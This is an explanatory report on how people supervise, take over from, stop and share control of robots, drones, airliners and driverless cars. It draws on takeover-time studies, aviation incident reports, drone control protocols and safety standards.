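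ISO 25785-1, an international standard that could settle such questions for industrial robots, is still in draft. ISO's *Robotics* listed it as a committee draft under consultation in mid-2026. It covers legged and wheeled robots that need active control to keep their balance, in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It excludes home robots and robots whose speed and direction are entirely under a person's control, so it would not cover a fully teleoperated humanoid. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US automation trade association A3, said in ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part and that they aimed to publish the standard around May 2028.

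### Starting again

After an emergency stop, ISO requires the machine to stay stopped until someone deliberately resets it by releasing the button. The reset may allow a restart but must not itself restart the machine.

An autonomous robot can easily break the rule that releasing the stop button must not restart it. Suppose someone stops the inspection robot on its way to the dock, and the navigation software keeps sending 1 m/s to the motors. If releasing the button restores power and nothing else holds the robot still, it will drive off while that person's hand is still on the button. As after a spoken "stop", the robot has to discard the old commands and wait for a new one. According to Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop and Recovery Procedures*, the user of an RBQ robot twists the button to release it and then gives a separate command to stand.

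*3 Intended resetting*, from the stop-switch maker IDEC, cites another ISO requirement that the instructions tell users to look for the reason for the stop before they release the button. The reason may not be obvious from the robot's appearance. Boston Dynamics reports that some viewers of a viral clip of Digit thought the robot had deactivated itself because of the nature of its work. Agility told the Associated Press that it had not.

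Pilz's *When the emergency stop is operated on a machine* explains that people may reset an emergency stop only at the device that triggered it, not from a central control room. A remote operator therefore cannot reset a button that someone pressed on the robot. Someone may have to walk a long way to reset it, but the rule protects the person who pressed it, who may still have a hand caught in the robot's leg. If the operator used the stop on her own console, she can reset it there, but she may have only the robot's camera to check whether anyone is kneeling beside it.

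When several people work on one machine, IDEC suggests that each of them padlock the pressed emergency stop button and keep the key, so that nobody can reset it while someone else is still working. But ISO warns that an emergency stop does not count as protection against unexpected start-up. Before repairing the inspection robot, a technician should isolate its battery, which would still power the motors if only the charger were unplugged.

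## Whether the operator can take over in time, and how control is handed back

The inspection robot's operator can fail to take over in time even with a working joystick. Suppose she is writing a report when the robot loses track of its position and sends a request for help. She has to notice the request, understand what is wrong, decide what to do and act. She must then stabilise the robot by correcting her first movements until it goes where she wants. If noticing takes 1 s, understanding 4 s, deciding 2 s, acting 1 s and stabilising 4 s, she first moves the stick after 8 s but has the robot under control only after 12 s.

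People do not always go through these stages in order. A startled operator may grab the stick before looking at the video, in which case her first touch shows only that she has reached the control.

### Why the first touch is not control

Most measurements of takeover come from cars that drive themselves until they reach their limits and then ask the driver to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and found that researchers measure takeover time in two ways. Some measure until the driver presses a button or puts her hands on the wheel. Others measure until she deliberately steers or brakes, which usually means turning the wheel by more than 2° or pressing the brake past 10% of its travel. Liang and colleagues prefer the second measure, partly because the time drivers need to get their hands into place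 varies little between situations. That movement may be largely a reflex, in which case its timing would be a poor measure of whether drivers have understood the situation.

Drivers in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* took an average of 3.12 s to react to a takeover request by pressing a button, then another 3.89 s to regain control of the car. Across the 540 samples, reaction times ranged from 1.95 to 5.55 s, and the time to regain control ranged from 0.05 to 21.20 s. A system that recorded a successful takeover at the button press would miss more than half of the average delay and would not distinguish a driver who regained control almost immediately from one who needed another 21 s.

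If a robot stopped avoiding obstacles as soon as the operator touched the controls, and she needed the same 3.89 s, it would travel almost 4 m at 1 m/s with nobody properly in control. Keeping obstacle avoidance on for a few seconds after a takeover would reduce this risk.

### How long a takeover takes

Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which the average takeover time was 2.72 s, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s. In 1,143 cases reported by four vehicle manufacturers, the average was 1.14 s.

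A few operators usually take much longer than the rest to take over, and the average takeover time doesn't show this. If nine operators need 2 s each and a tenth needs 12 s, the average is 3 s, but a robot that allows 3 s will give up control 9 s before the tenth operator is ready.

People react faster when the danger is urgent and more slowly when they are busy with something else, especially something that takes thought. The evidence on the effect of age is mixed. Liang and colleagues list 23 factors that affect takeover time and note that experiments often differ in several of them at once, which makes their results hard to compare. Researchers also widely use simulators, where takeover times can differ substantially from those in real cars.

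Drivers may need more warning to take over well than to take over quickly. According to studies cited in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, drivers reacted fastest with 3 s of warning and most safely with 7 s, but understood the situation best with 16 to 30 s. A UK government publication, *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, gives a similar range of 3 to 20 s for regaining awareness. But drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm.

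Liang and colleagues therefore suggest predicting how long the driver will need and adding a buffer. In the studies they compared, the recommended warning was 6.00 s longer than the average takeover time of 2.65 s. An inspection robot moving at 1.5 m/s would have to request help about 13 m before the problem to give that much warning. The two cars tested in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* gave far less, issuing takeover requests an average of 0.56 s and 0.47 s before leaving their lanes.

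In a thesis on how long remote operators need to understand a situation, Mutzenich (2022) argues that they have the further disadvantage of inevitably understanding it less well than someone in the vehicle.

*Quantifying the Remote Driver's Interaction with 5G-Enabled Level 4 Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes a test with a 40-tonne automated truck on a delivery route in northeast England. Remote drivers responded to the truck's requests after 2.9 s on average when they were watching the truck, and the same drivers took 8.2 s when they were reading on a tablet. A hand movement or a spoken word counted as a response, so these times do not include the time needed to get the truck under control. Reading also delayed the drivers' decisions, such as whether the truck should proceed, by 4.2 s.

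The truck stopped before requesting someone to drive it, so a slow response delayed it but did not cause a collision. Most wheeled robots can do the same, but drones and humanoids cannot always stop safely, so takeover time remains a safety problem for them.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

An operator who only supervises a robot can lose track of what it is doing, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes it as losing the ability to perceive what is happening, understand it or anticipate what comes next. The operator may then miss a failure, or notice it but take longer to work out what to do.

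Making a robot more reliable can make it harder for its operator to take over in time. An operator whose robot needs help once a month, rather than every ten minutes, has less reason to keep watching. She will probably find something else to do, and she will be out of practice when the request comes. People who supervise systems that almost never fail also tend to overestimate them and pay less attention, which researchers call complacency.

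Gouraud and colleagues credit Parasuraman and colleagues with the first experimental evidence of complacency. Volunteers who were not pilots did three tasks in a flight simulator: tracking, managing fuel and monitoring the aircraft's systems for faults. When they did the monitoring themselves, they detected over 70% of the faults. When automation did the monitoring and they had to catch its failures while doing the other two tasks by hand, they detected substantially fewer. People who only had to supervise the automation showed no such decline.

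This suggests that the main problem was competition for attention. An operator who writes reports while her robot drives is at more risk than one who only watches it, at least over the length of an experiment. Over a whole shift, even an operator with no other task may lose focus. In another simulator study that Gouraud and colleagues describe, pilots thought about unrelated matters more often when the automation did more and they did not interact with it.

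The experiment compared automated with manual monitoring, so it does not directly show that greater reliability makes people less vigilant. Better evidence comes from a simple laboratory task in which people detected a smaller share of signals when signals were rarer. Neither experiment involved people who had worked with the same robot for months.

A more reliable robot may be safer even if its operator becomes less vigilant. Suppose a robot makes 100 errors a year and its operator catches 80. An improved version makes ten, and she catches only five, so the number she misses falls from 20 to five. But a designer who assumed she would still catch 80% would expect only two missed errors, and might leave out a safeguard needed for the other three.

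### Why people intervene

Nordhoff (2024), in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Drivers mentioned turns most often as a reason for disengaging (186 mentions), followed by objects and events on the road (149) and failures they expected (138). Heavy traffic had 80 mentions and bad weather 75. Drivers also switched the system off for reasons that had little to do with what the car could handle: a passenger was uncomfortable (28), they enjoyed driving (17) or they wanted to avoid angering other road users (12).

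A program produced these figures by counting a mention whenever two key terms appeared close together in a transcript. One driver could add several mentions, so the figures don't show how often each reason led to a disengagement. Nordhoff recruited the drivers, 91% of them men, from online communities.

It is also hard to tell how many of these disengagements were necessary. If a driver brakes because she expects the car to miss a red light, nobody finds out whether it would have stopped. One way to find out is to run the same task with and without someone who can intervene.

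Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, studied teams of three or four ground robots searching for objects such as helmets, ropes and a mannequin. The missions were four earlier runs in caves and 12 half-hour runs on a test site. In six of the test-site runs, an operator could direct or drive the robots. In the other six, the robots explored by themselves and the operator only confirmed what they found.

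The robots found 90 of 96 objects with an operator directing them and 81 without one. Most of the difference came from one pair of missions in which an added obstacle had created a narrow gap. The robots got stuck and found only seven objects by themselves, compared with 14 when an operator helped them through. In the last pair, both teams found all 16 objects, but the robots without an operator finished about four minutes sooner.

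Only two people, both experts with the system, operated the robots and gave interviews afterwards. They intervened to save time, to get robots through narrow gaps and to send them to areas they had missed. One mentioned "panic" when he knew there were still objects to find. The other said that trouble with the robots had put him in a bad mood, and that he had wanted to intervene more often that day. They said some of the hints they gave the robots were probably unnecessary.

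An unnecessary intervention can also do damage. In a separate cave run, operators who distrusted the software took over, and in the process robots rolled over and broke hardware. During one mission without intervention, however, a Spot walked into a grassy area and fell, and the operator watching said he would have steered it away. After watching the robots work alone, both operators said they would rely on them more.

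Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, found that waiting can itself prompt people to intervene. Twenty-four people watched videos from three to nine simulated self-driving vehicles and could call a remote driver for any that seemed stuck. The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely they were to call (r = 0.83). More than half of the unnecessary calls came while passengers were getting in or out, when the screen showed no progress. Bogg and Birrell attribute this partly to action bias, a preference for doing something over waiting.

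Normally, the border around a vehicle's video changed colour after the vehicle had stood still for ten seconds. When the researchers left out this alert, people called more often, whether or not the vehicle needed help. The researchers had expected them to miss vehicles that needed help. The alert may have reassured people that the software had registered the stop. However, the researchers always removed the alert from a vehicle's last event in a trial, so fatigue or practice could have contributed.

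People mostly accepted the vehicle's assessment. They called a driver 92% of the time when the vehicle requested one and refrained 94% of the time when it did not. This prevents many unnecessary interventions, but it also means a robot that fails to detect its own problem may not get help.

### Handing control back to the robot

Once the operator has dealt with the problem, she will usually want the robot to carry on by itself. But Kortenkamp and colleagues pointed out that the robot does not know what she changed.

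Their remedy starts while the person is still in control. Their software separates monitoring from action, so the robot can keep tracking the task while someone else carries it out. For example, if an electrical switch has failed and the person uses a manual one instead, a camera can record the change. The inspection robot could similarly keep updating its position, map and battery estimate while its operator drives.

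When the operator hands back control, the robot checks only what her actions are likely to have affected, because checking everything would take too long. After a grasp, for instance, it checks all its arms. Its sensors cannot detect every change, so the operator needs a way to tell it what she knows, for example if she has heard that the corridor to the dock is about to close. She must also be able to see what the robot has recorded so that she knows what to correct.

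The operator also needs to see what the robot is about to do. A message such as "Driving to dock by corridor B, arriving with 8% charge" lets her correct the route before the robot moves. If she wanted the robot to finish its inspection first, the message shows her that it misunderstood.

The robot should then wait for the operator's consent. In one mode of Kortenkamp and colleagues' system, the robot asks before every basic action whether the person or the robot should perform it. Answering each time soon becomes tedious, so they recommend letting people approve groups of actions. They had only begun to build the system, mostly in simulation, and did not measure whether these steps prevented errors.

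*A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a similar sequence based on expert interviews. The remote operator brings the vehicle to a safe state, requests autonomous driving, and watches the vehicle until the two disconnect. One expert stressed that the vehicle must first report that it can drive itself again. Without that message, the operator might hand control back to software that still cannot handle whatever stopped the vehicle.

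The situation can change while the operator is deciding. If she spends 20 seconds reading the plan, someone may have walked in front of the robot, so the software has to check the robot's surroundings again just before it moves. The display should also confirm that the robot has taken control. Rea and Seo (2022), in *Still Not Solved*, note that operators can be confused about whether a robot is acting on its own or on their command.

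Old commands can cause problems even when the robot's picture of the world is correct. Suppose the operator takes over while the robot is driving to inspection point 7, drives it to points 7, 8 and 9, and then hands back control. If point 7 is still in the robot's queue, the robot goes back and inspects it again.

To keep outdated commands from running after the operator hands back control, the software could number each period of control and attach that number to every command. When period 6 begins, the software would reject anything left over from period 4 or 5 unless she approves it again. Spot's lease system similarly rejects commands from a previous owner. Deleting commands above a certain age would not work, because an hour-old instruction to finish the round may still be valid, while a speed command may be outdated after two seconds.

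A robot that resumes its task whenever the operator releases the stick, as the ISAE robot did, skips most of these steps. Resuming automatically may be acceptable after a half-second nudge around a chair, when little has changed. After five minutes of manual driving, the robot should stay where it is until the operator has seen and approved its plan.

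## When several people give commands at once

More than one person may be allowed to drive the inspection robot. A technician beside the pipe joint might use a tablet to back it away and make room while the remote operator is driving it forwards. The best evidence on such conflicts comes from aviation, because airliners have two sets of flight controls and record what each pilot does with them.

### Two pilots on the controls

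On an airliner, one pilot flies while the other monitors, but the monitoring pilot can still move the controls.

The two sidesticks of an Airbus A320 move independently, so neither pilot can feel what the other is doing. According to FlyByWire, a project that simulates the aircraft, the flight software adds the two inputs and limits the total to the full deflection of one stick. Two green lights come on and a recorded voice announces "dual input".

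Each stick also has a button that gives its pilot priority. A contributor to *A320 Dual input and side-stick priority*, a thread on a pilots' forum, explains that the aircraft ignores the other stick while a pilot holds the button. If both pilots press, the last to press has priority. A red arrow then lights up in front of the pilot who has lost priority, and a voice announces which side has it, according to A320Sim's *Sidestick Priority*. Either pilot can take priority back by pressing again, so the button settles a conflict only if the other pilot accepts the result. Airbus training material therefore covers the callouts for taking priority as well as the technique.

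The Boeing 777 has conventional control columns that normally move together, so each pilot can feel the other's push. If the pilots oppose each other with a force difference of more than about 23 kilograms-force (226 N), a mechanism lets the columns move separately. It is meant to keep one column usable when the other jams. While the columns are separated, the aircraft follows the average of their positions, according to *Dual inputs*, an analysis by the French air accident investigation authority (BEA). The columns link up again when the opposing forces fall below the threshold.

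Suppose the co-pilot pulls back to 80% of full travel while the captain pushes forward to 50%, hard enough to separate the columns on the 777. Counting nose-up as positive, the aircraft receives these commands:

| Situation | Airbus A320 | Boeing 777 |
|---|---|---|
| Co-pilot +80%, captain −50% | +30% | +15% |
| Both pilots +80% | +100% (160% before the limit) | +80% |
| Captain takes over at −50% | −50% while he holds the button | −50% once the co-pilot lets go |

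When the co-pilot tries to raise the nose and the captain tries to lower it, both aircraft raise it less than the co-pilot asked for. The co-pilot sees a weak response and the captain sees a wrong one, so each has a reason to increase his input. On the Airbus, the captain can take control alone by pressing a button, at least until the co-pilot presses his own. On the 777, the captain has to announce that he is taking control and rely on the co-pilot to release the column.

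### What the French investigators found

BEA's *Serious incident to the Boeing 777 registered F-GSQJ operated by Air France* describes a flight from New York that was approaching Paris on 5 April 2022. The co-pilot was flying by hand and could see nothing outside. A bank angle of only 6° surprised him, and he abandoned the approach. He pulled the nose up so quickly that it surprised the captain, who pushed the other way. Both pilots then worked the controls for 53 seconds. The columns were separated in pitch for 12 of those seconds, and they separated briefly in roll twice. The crew regained control and made a second approach without further trouble.

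A day earlier, an Air Tahiti ATR 72, a twin-propeller airliner, had met a sudden change of wind just before landing at Hiva Oa in French Polynesia. According to BEA's *Serious incident to ATR72-212A registered F-ORVS* (2025), the captain, who was monitoring, grabbed the controls without announcing it. He and the co-pilot pushed in opposite directions for about ten seconds, through a hard landing and into the climb that followed, even after the captain announced that he was taking control.

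On an ATR, opposing forces of 500 to 550 N on each column uncouple the two halves of the elevator, and the crew cannot reconnect them in flight. Each pilot then controls only the half on his side. In 2014, an ATR 72 suddenly gained speed while descending towards Sydney. The co-pilot pulled the nose up to slow down, and the captain took hold of the controls without telling him. The co-pilot, unaware of this, then pushed the nose down. The resulting manoeuvre exceeded the aircraft's load limit, damaged its tail and injured a member of the cabin crew.

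In all three cases, the captain reacted instinctively to what he saw as an immediate danger. A 2006 Airbus analysis, summarised by BEA, found that instinctive reactions involved larger and longer movements than accidental touches or small corrections made for comfort. But a small correction can also lead the pilots to work against each other if the pilot flying does not know where it came from and tries to counter it. Similarly, if the technician nudges the robot from his tablet, the operator could easily see an unexplained drift on her video and steer against it.

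The crews involved had procedures for announcing a change of control, and the ATR's manufacturer considers those procedures sufficient. It told the ATSB, the Australian transport safety investigator, that large airliners are designed on the assumption that one pilot flies, and that standard procedures prevent dual inputs. The ATSB had found that when both pilots act, the flexible connection between the columns changes how the aircraft handles and could make it hard to control. It expects dual inputs to continue and points out that training does not remove a design weakness. The two later incidents in France and Polynesia support that expectation, since both crews had the procedure and neither followed it in time.

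After the 777 incident, Air France searched five years of flight data from its 777s and 787s for moments in manual flight when both pilots applied force in pitch for more than a second. The search found no other case of separated controls. When both pilots did apply force, the pilot flying had typically begun to raise the nose at take-off or just before touchdown, and the monitoring pilot briefly joined in. On the 777s in 2022, there were 0.4 such events per 1,000 flights. On the airline's Airbuses, the rate of reported events was 0.44 per 1,000.

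BEA considers the two rates comparable but notes that 777 pilots reported a much smaller proportion of their events. It attributes this difference to the Airbus warning, which encourages crews to file a report. The warning tells both pilots what has just happened, whereas a 777 pilot may feel only some resistance in the column, with nothing to identify a colleague as the cause. BEA also found that pilots are generally unaware that opposing inputs can separate the controls, so even those who notice such inputs may not think them worth reporting.

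Dual inputs may not be equally common on the two types, even though the rates are similar. The 777 figure comes from a search of recorded data, which misses anything shorter than a second, and the Airbus figure depends on crews filing reports. If Airbus crews reported only half of their dual inputs, the true rate would be 0.88 per 1,000 flights, more than twice the rate detected on the 777s.

Someone who runs robots with two consoles has the same counting problem. If the system gives no warning and nobody searches the logs, a few operator complaints a year are weak evidence of how often two people steer at once.

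### Deciding who may drive a robot

An operator at a remote console cannot feel the commands the technician enters on a tablet, just as an Airbus pilot cannot feel the other pilot's stick move. Adding or averaging their commands would make them cancel each other, as described earlier for blending, so robots usually accept steering from one person at a time. Designers can choose that person in several ways.

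The simplest rule is first come, first served. In *Multi GCS Connection Behaviour*, a question on a forum for Parrot drone developers, a developer connected two ground stations to one drone and found that the first to connect received control. Both stations kept receiving the drone's heartbeat, so both seemed to be working. The developer knew no way to tell which one had control except to send messages and wait for responses. Under this rule, the inspection robot would follow commands from whoever opened the program first that morning, even if the technician was standing in front of it with a better view.

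The designer could instead rank the operators, much as twist_mux ranks its sources. If the technician ranks above the remote operator, he can move the robot away from himself by touching his tablet, without asking anyone. But the designer has to fix the ranking before anyone knows who will have the better information. The technician might also lean on the tablet by accident while the remote operator is steering the robot past his colleague. She then loses control and may blame the radio link.

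With explicit transfer, one person holds control until she releases it or agrees to a request for it. This prevents accidental takeovers, but it delays anyone else who has a good reason to drive. It also requires that others be able to reach the holder.

A stop command does not need the same restriction. If the operator and the technician both tell the robot to stop, it can obey both, but it cannot go forwards for one and backwards for the other. It is therefore sensible to let anyone stop the robot but only one person steer it. For a drone, the stop command would have to mean "hover" or "land", not "cut motor power".

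Industrial robots have a similar division. IDEC lists "Local control, remote control, and single point-of-control" among the new sections in the 2025 edition of the second part of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for these robots. The standard's 2011 edition had already defined a single point of control as an arrangement in which only one source can start the robot's motion and no other source can override it. A colleague in the control room therefore cannot start an arm while a technician is working beside it with a handheld controller, but can still use the emergency stop.

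### A transfer of control, step by step

MAVLink, a widely used set of messages between drones and ground stations, has a protocol for passing control from one station to another. The draft in MAVLink's *Dialect* gives control to one station at a time. About once a second, the drone broadcasts which station has control and whether others may take over without permission, which would have answered the Parrot developer's question.

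Suppose station A has control and does not allow takeovers, and the operator at station B wants to fly the drone.

1. Station B sends a request. The drone refuses it and notifies station A.
2. Station A acknowledges the notice. Its operator can release control, allow a takeover or do nothing.
3. If she allows a takeover, station B has ten seconds to take control. Because the drone rejected the first request, B has to send another.
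4. The drone accepts the second request and broadcasts that B has control. If B waits too long, A withdraws the permission and B has to start again.

If A's operator does nothing, she keeps control. The request can include a time limit of 3 to 60 seconds. Both stations use it to show a countdown, so B's operator knows when to treat silence as a refusal. If A had already allowed takeovers, or if no station had control, the drone would have accepted B's first request immediately.

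The protocol transfers the right to send commands but doesn't ensure that the new pilot is ready. MAVLink leaves the two pilots to coordinate a safe handover by other means, such as talking. If B's pilot takes control with the stick pushed fully forward, the drone may lurch, much as a robot can when an operator's input passes the override threshold.

The transfer works less well if A has lost contact. Station B's request reaches the drone, but the drone's notice cannot reach A. The drone will keep rejecting B's requests because the draft includes no automatic release when the holder loses contact. Meanwhile, according to ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe*, a multicopter running that autopilot will start whatever response its owner has configured, which might be to fly home. By default, this happens after five seconds without a heartbeat from the ground station. B's pilot has a working link and may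 be able to see a better place to land, but cannot steer the drone there.

The failsafe also has to monitor the heartbeat from the pilot's own station. If it accepted one from any station, B's heartbeat would keep the failsafe from starting when the pilot's station lost contact, and the drone would continue without a pilot who could reach it.

One remedy is to release control automatically after a period without contact, as Spot's lease system does when a lease goes stale. MAVLink's *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol* gives a possible basis for the timing, since systems on radio links typically send a heartbeat once a second and treat another system as disconnected after missing four or five. Suppose pilot A's link to a drone drops and the drone releases control after five seconds. Pilot B takes control at six seconds, and A's link returns at eight, with A still holding the stick to the left.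 The drone must ignore A's stick, and A's screen must show that B is flying. With a much shorter limit, A could lose control every time the drone passed behind a building.

Station A's operator could also allow takeovers before flying to the edge of radio range. Station B could then take control as soon as she lost contact, but it could also take control by mistake while her link was still working.

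The draft's strict exclusivity has another drawback. Under the draft, a drone controlled by one station should accept only requests for control from other stations. If B's pilot sees a helicopter approaching, he cannot order the drone to land without first getting control, so he would need a separate way to stop it.

A later version of the protocol relaxes this restriction. *Multi GCS update* (Davidsastresas, 2026) proposed changes to QGroundControl, an open-source ground station program, to support one primary station and several secondary ones. Only the primary can steer by joystick, but the secondaries can send other commands and missions. A secondary could therefore presumably tell the drone to land. It could also send a new mission while the primary's pilot was steering around a mast, so the two can still give conflicting instructions.

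The permissions can also be broader than intended, because the program gives the drone a continuous range of station numbers to accept. If someone names stations 200 and 254 as secondaries, the range also admits the 53 numbers between them, and the proposed version displays a warning. Another option, still on the to-do list in June 2026, would let a station take control automatically when someone moved its joystick past a threshold. This would make transfers faster, but someone who bumped a joystick at one station could accidentally take control from a pilot at another.

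The protocol is designed for operators who cooperate. Davidsastresas (2025), introducing an earlier version of QGroundControl's support for it, wrote that it does not attempt to cover security and that the operators should be in contact with one another. The protocol can prevent two colleagues from steering at once, but keeping an intruder out requires separate protection.

### Instructions given at different times

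People can also give a robot contradictory instructions hours apart. Suppose a shift supervisor closes corridor B to robots until 15:00. At 14:00 the operator, who does not know this, tells the inspection robot to reach the pipe joint by 14:30. The planner's usual route goes through corridor B. Nobody is touching a joystick, so a dual-input warning would not detect the conflict.

Many simple systems follow the latest instruction. Under that rule, the robot would enter the closed corridor, and the supervisor probably wouldn't know until they encountered it there. Always obeying the more senior person would keep the corridor clear but could cancel an urgent inspection, even if another route was available.

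Myers and Morley (2002), in *Conflict Management for Agent Guidance*, proposed a more flexible approach for software agents that follow policies set by people. Their method uses the policies to rank possible plans, and when policies conflict, it can also widen the range of plans the agent considers. In the example, the robot would look for a route through corridor C, a four-minute detour that might satisfy both people, before deciding whose instruction to break.

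If no such route exists, the robot has to tell both the operator and the supervisor. A message such as "Joint cannot be reached by 14:30. Shift supervisor closed corridor B until 15:00" lets the operator know whom to call. If the report left out the supervisor, she might assume that the planner was at fault and drive the robot through by hand. The supervisor should get a message too, because he may have closed the corridor for a delivery that arrived early and be willing to reopen it.

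The robot needs to store who gave each instruction, when it expires and, ideally, why it was given. The reason matters because the robot might be allowed into an area closed for cleaning to make an urgent inspection, but should not be allowed into one closed for a gas leak.

### Driverless cars

A driverless taxi receives instructions from people who may never have met. A passenger chooses the destination and can ask to get out early. The company's remote staff answer queries the car sends, although it may be able to reject their advice. The company can also recall its whole fleet. A police officer may wave the car through a red light or hold it at a green one.

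A single ranking of these people works poorly, because they have authority over different things. Suppose a passenger presses the button to pull over just as a firefighter waves the car past a hose. The car should drive on, since the firefighter decides where it may stop at the scene. But the passenger still decides whether to end her trip, so the car should remember her request and stop at the next suitable place. If the firefighter's signal cancelled every lower-ranking command, the car would take her to her original destination.

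Remote staff can also be too busy to answer. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across a large part of the city. According to Waymo, which operates driverless taxis there, its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before proceeding. The company reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the surge in requests created a backlog, and some of the delayed answers added to congestion. While city officials were urging people to stay off the roads, Waymo suspended its service and directed its cars to pull over and park.

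Such a backlog can grow quickly. If 20 remote staff each need 30 seconds to answer a question, they can handle 40 questions a minute. If the cars send 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After ten minutes, 200 questions are waiting, and a car that sends another will wait five minutes at the junction. A police officer standing there could clear the junction in seconds if the car accepted the officer's signal in place of an answer from remote staff.

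Before following a police officer's signals, a driverless car would have to recognise him as an officer. A camera can detect a uniform and an arm movement, but a construction worker may make a similar gesture to a lorry behind the car, and a prankster can buy a high-visibility jacket. The officer could instead speak to the company's staff, who can ask him who he is and what he wants. That takes longer, and he may have to wait in the same queue as cars that need the staff's help.

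Emergency services can also give orders for a whole area. Under California law, emergency officials can send a company a message that requires it to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. A passenger who lives there will want to go home, and the car will have to tell her why it is dropping her off several streets away.

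## Systems designed to overrule the operator

A driverless taxi may drop its passenger several streets from home because an emergency official ordered it to. Other machines overrule the person in charge because of their own sensor readings, without an order from anyone. The inspection robot, for example, turns toward its dock while the operator holds the stick forward.

### The case for limiting override, and the case against

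The operator may be unfit to give commands. A fighter pilot can black out in a hard turn, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* also lists disorientation, mental overload and fixation on a target as deadly risks. Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of pilot deaths in the F-16.

A command can also come from the wrong person, such as someone who bumps a joystick at another console, or it can arrive late. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds between its driverless cars and its US staff, and 250 milliseconds for staff abroad. If the video and the reply each take 250 milliseconds, a car moving at 15 m/s travels 7.5 m during the exchange, not counting the time the person needs to think.

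Some hazards leave no time for a person to decide. In the earlier example, where a colleague steps into the corridor, the inspection robot needed about 2.4 m to stop when it depended on the operator's button. It would need 0.7 m if its own scanner could start the brakes after 0.1 s. A colleague 1.5 m away is therefore safe only if the robot brakes without waiting for the operator.

The argument against such systems is that the machine may be wrong. A laser scanner can register steam from a leaking pipe as a wall, while the operator can see on her video that it is steam. The machine can be wrong even with good sensors. At Nagoya, the autopilot was climbing because of a mode a pilot had selected by accident.

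A simple calculation helps to weigh the two cases. Let p be the probability that the system is right when it disagrees with the operator, L the harm if it wrongly gives way, and W the harm if it wrongly overrules her. Overruling causes less expected harm when

p · L > (1 − p) · W, or p > W / (W + L).

If failing to stop for a person is 1,000 times as bad as stopping for nothing, a collision stop is worth having even if it is right in only 1% of disagreements, because the threshold is about 0.1%. If either mistake could crash an aircraft, the system has to be right more than half the time. The value of p has to come from cases in which the operator objected. A system that is right in 99% of all situations may do much worse in those, because an attentive operator usually has a reason to object. (A similar comparison appears in the off-switch game, a mathematical model of whether a robot should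 let a person switch it off.)

### Four designs

| Design | Trigger | Can the operator defeat it? | What tells the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic ground collision avoidance (fighters) | The predicted path is about to meet the ground | Yes | Symbols on the pilot's display, then the pull-up itself |
| Flight envelope protection (Airbus airliners) | A command would exceed a limit, such as the angle at which the wing stalls | Not with the stick | Marks on the flight displays show the limits |
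| Collision stop (mobile robots) | An object enters a zone around the robot | Depends on the robot, and sometimes only at low speed | A light or message, if the designer provides one |
| Rejection of remote advice (Waymo's cars) | The advice does not fit what the car's software has worked out | Not by advice alone, but someone in the car can disengage the software | Waymo's 2026 account does not say |

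The ground collision system, Auto GCAS, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it waits until the last moment, then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's fighters, says the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Waiting this long leaves the pilot free to fly low on purpose. It also makes the system more likely to be right to intervene, since a conscious pilot has few reasons to continue past that point. Defence Blog reports that the system needs no action from the pilot, but that the pilot can override it.

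The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes one of these pilots, a trainee who lost consciousness in a hard turn. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died in ground collisions in the last two months of 2014, when the Air Force had only begun to install the system, and that the system saved two other pilots within four months of its introduction.

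The laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. If the crashes cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, that would prevent about 74% of all such deaths. But the laboratory helped develop the system, and a count of saves leaves out needless pull-ups and crashes the system failed to prevent.

Flight envelope protection works all the time. In normal operation, the computers on an Airbus keep the aircraft from stalling or banking beyond 67°, however far the pilot moves the stick. The Boeing 777 instead makes the controls heavier near the aircraft's limits, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can exceed those limits.

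A limit that the pilot cannot override is dangerous if it relies on wrong measurements. In October 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas A330 sent the flight computers brief false readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing. The computers pitched the nose down twice, injuring at least 119 of the 315 people on board. The captain pulled back on his stick, but at first the aircraft did not respond.

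Mistakes by a collision stop on a mobile robot are usually less harmful, because a stationary robot rarely hurts anyone. The zone it monitors must be at least as long as the robot's stopping distance, and a larger zone causes more needless stops. The robot may also stop at a gap it could fit through and then need an operator's help.

When one of Waymo's cars asks remote staff for advice, it stays in control while it waits and keeps using new information after the answer arrives, according to Waymo (2024). If an adviser says that a lane is clear and a pedestrian then steps into it, the car can reject the advice. About 70 advisers are on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They respond to requests and do not watch the cars continuously, so a car that does not detect its own mistake may not get any advice.

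In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman objects that being "in charge" of driving doesn't mean doing all of it, so a person who gives guidance may still be doing part of the driving. *Advice, not control* doesn't report how often Waymo's cars reject advice or how often the advice turns out to have been right, figures that would make it clearer how much the car relies on that person.

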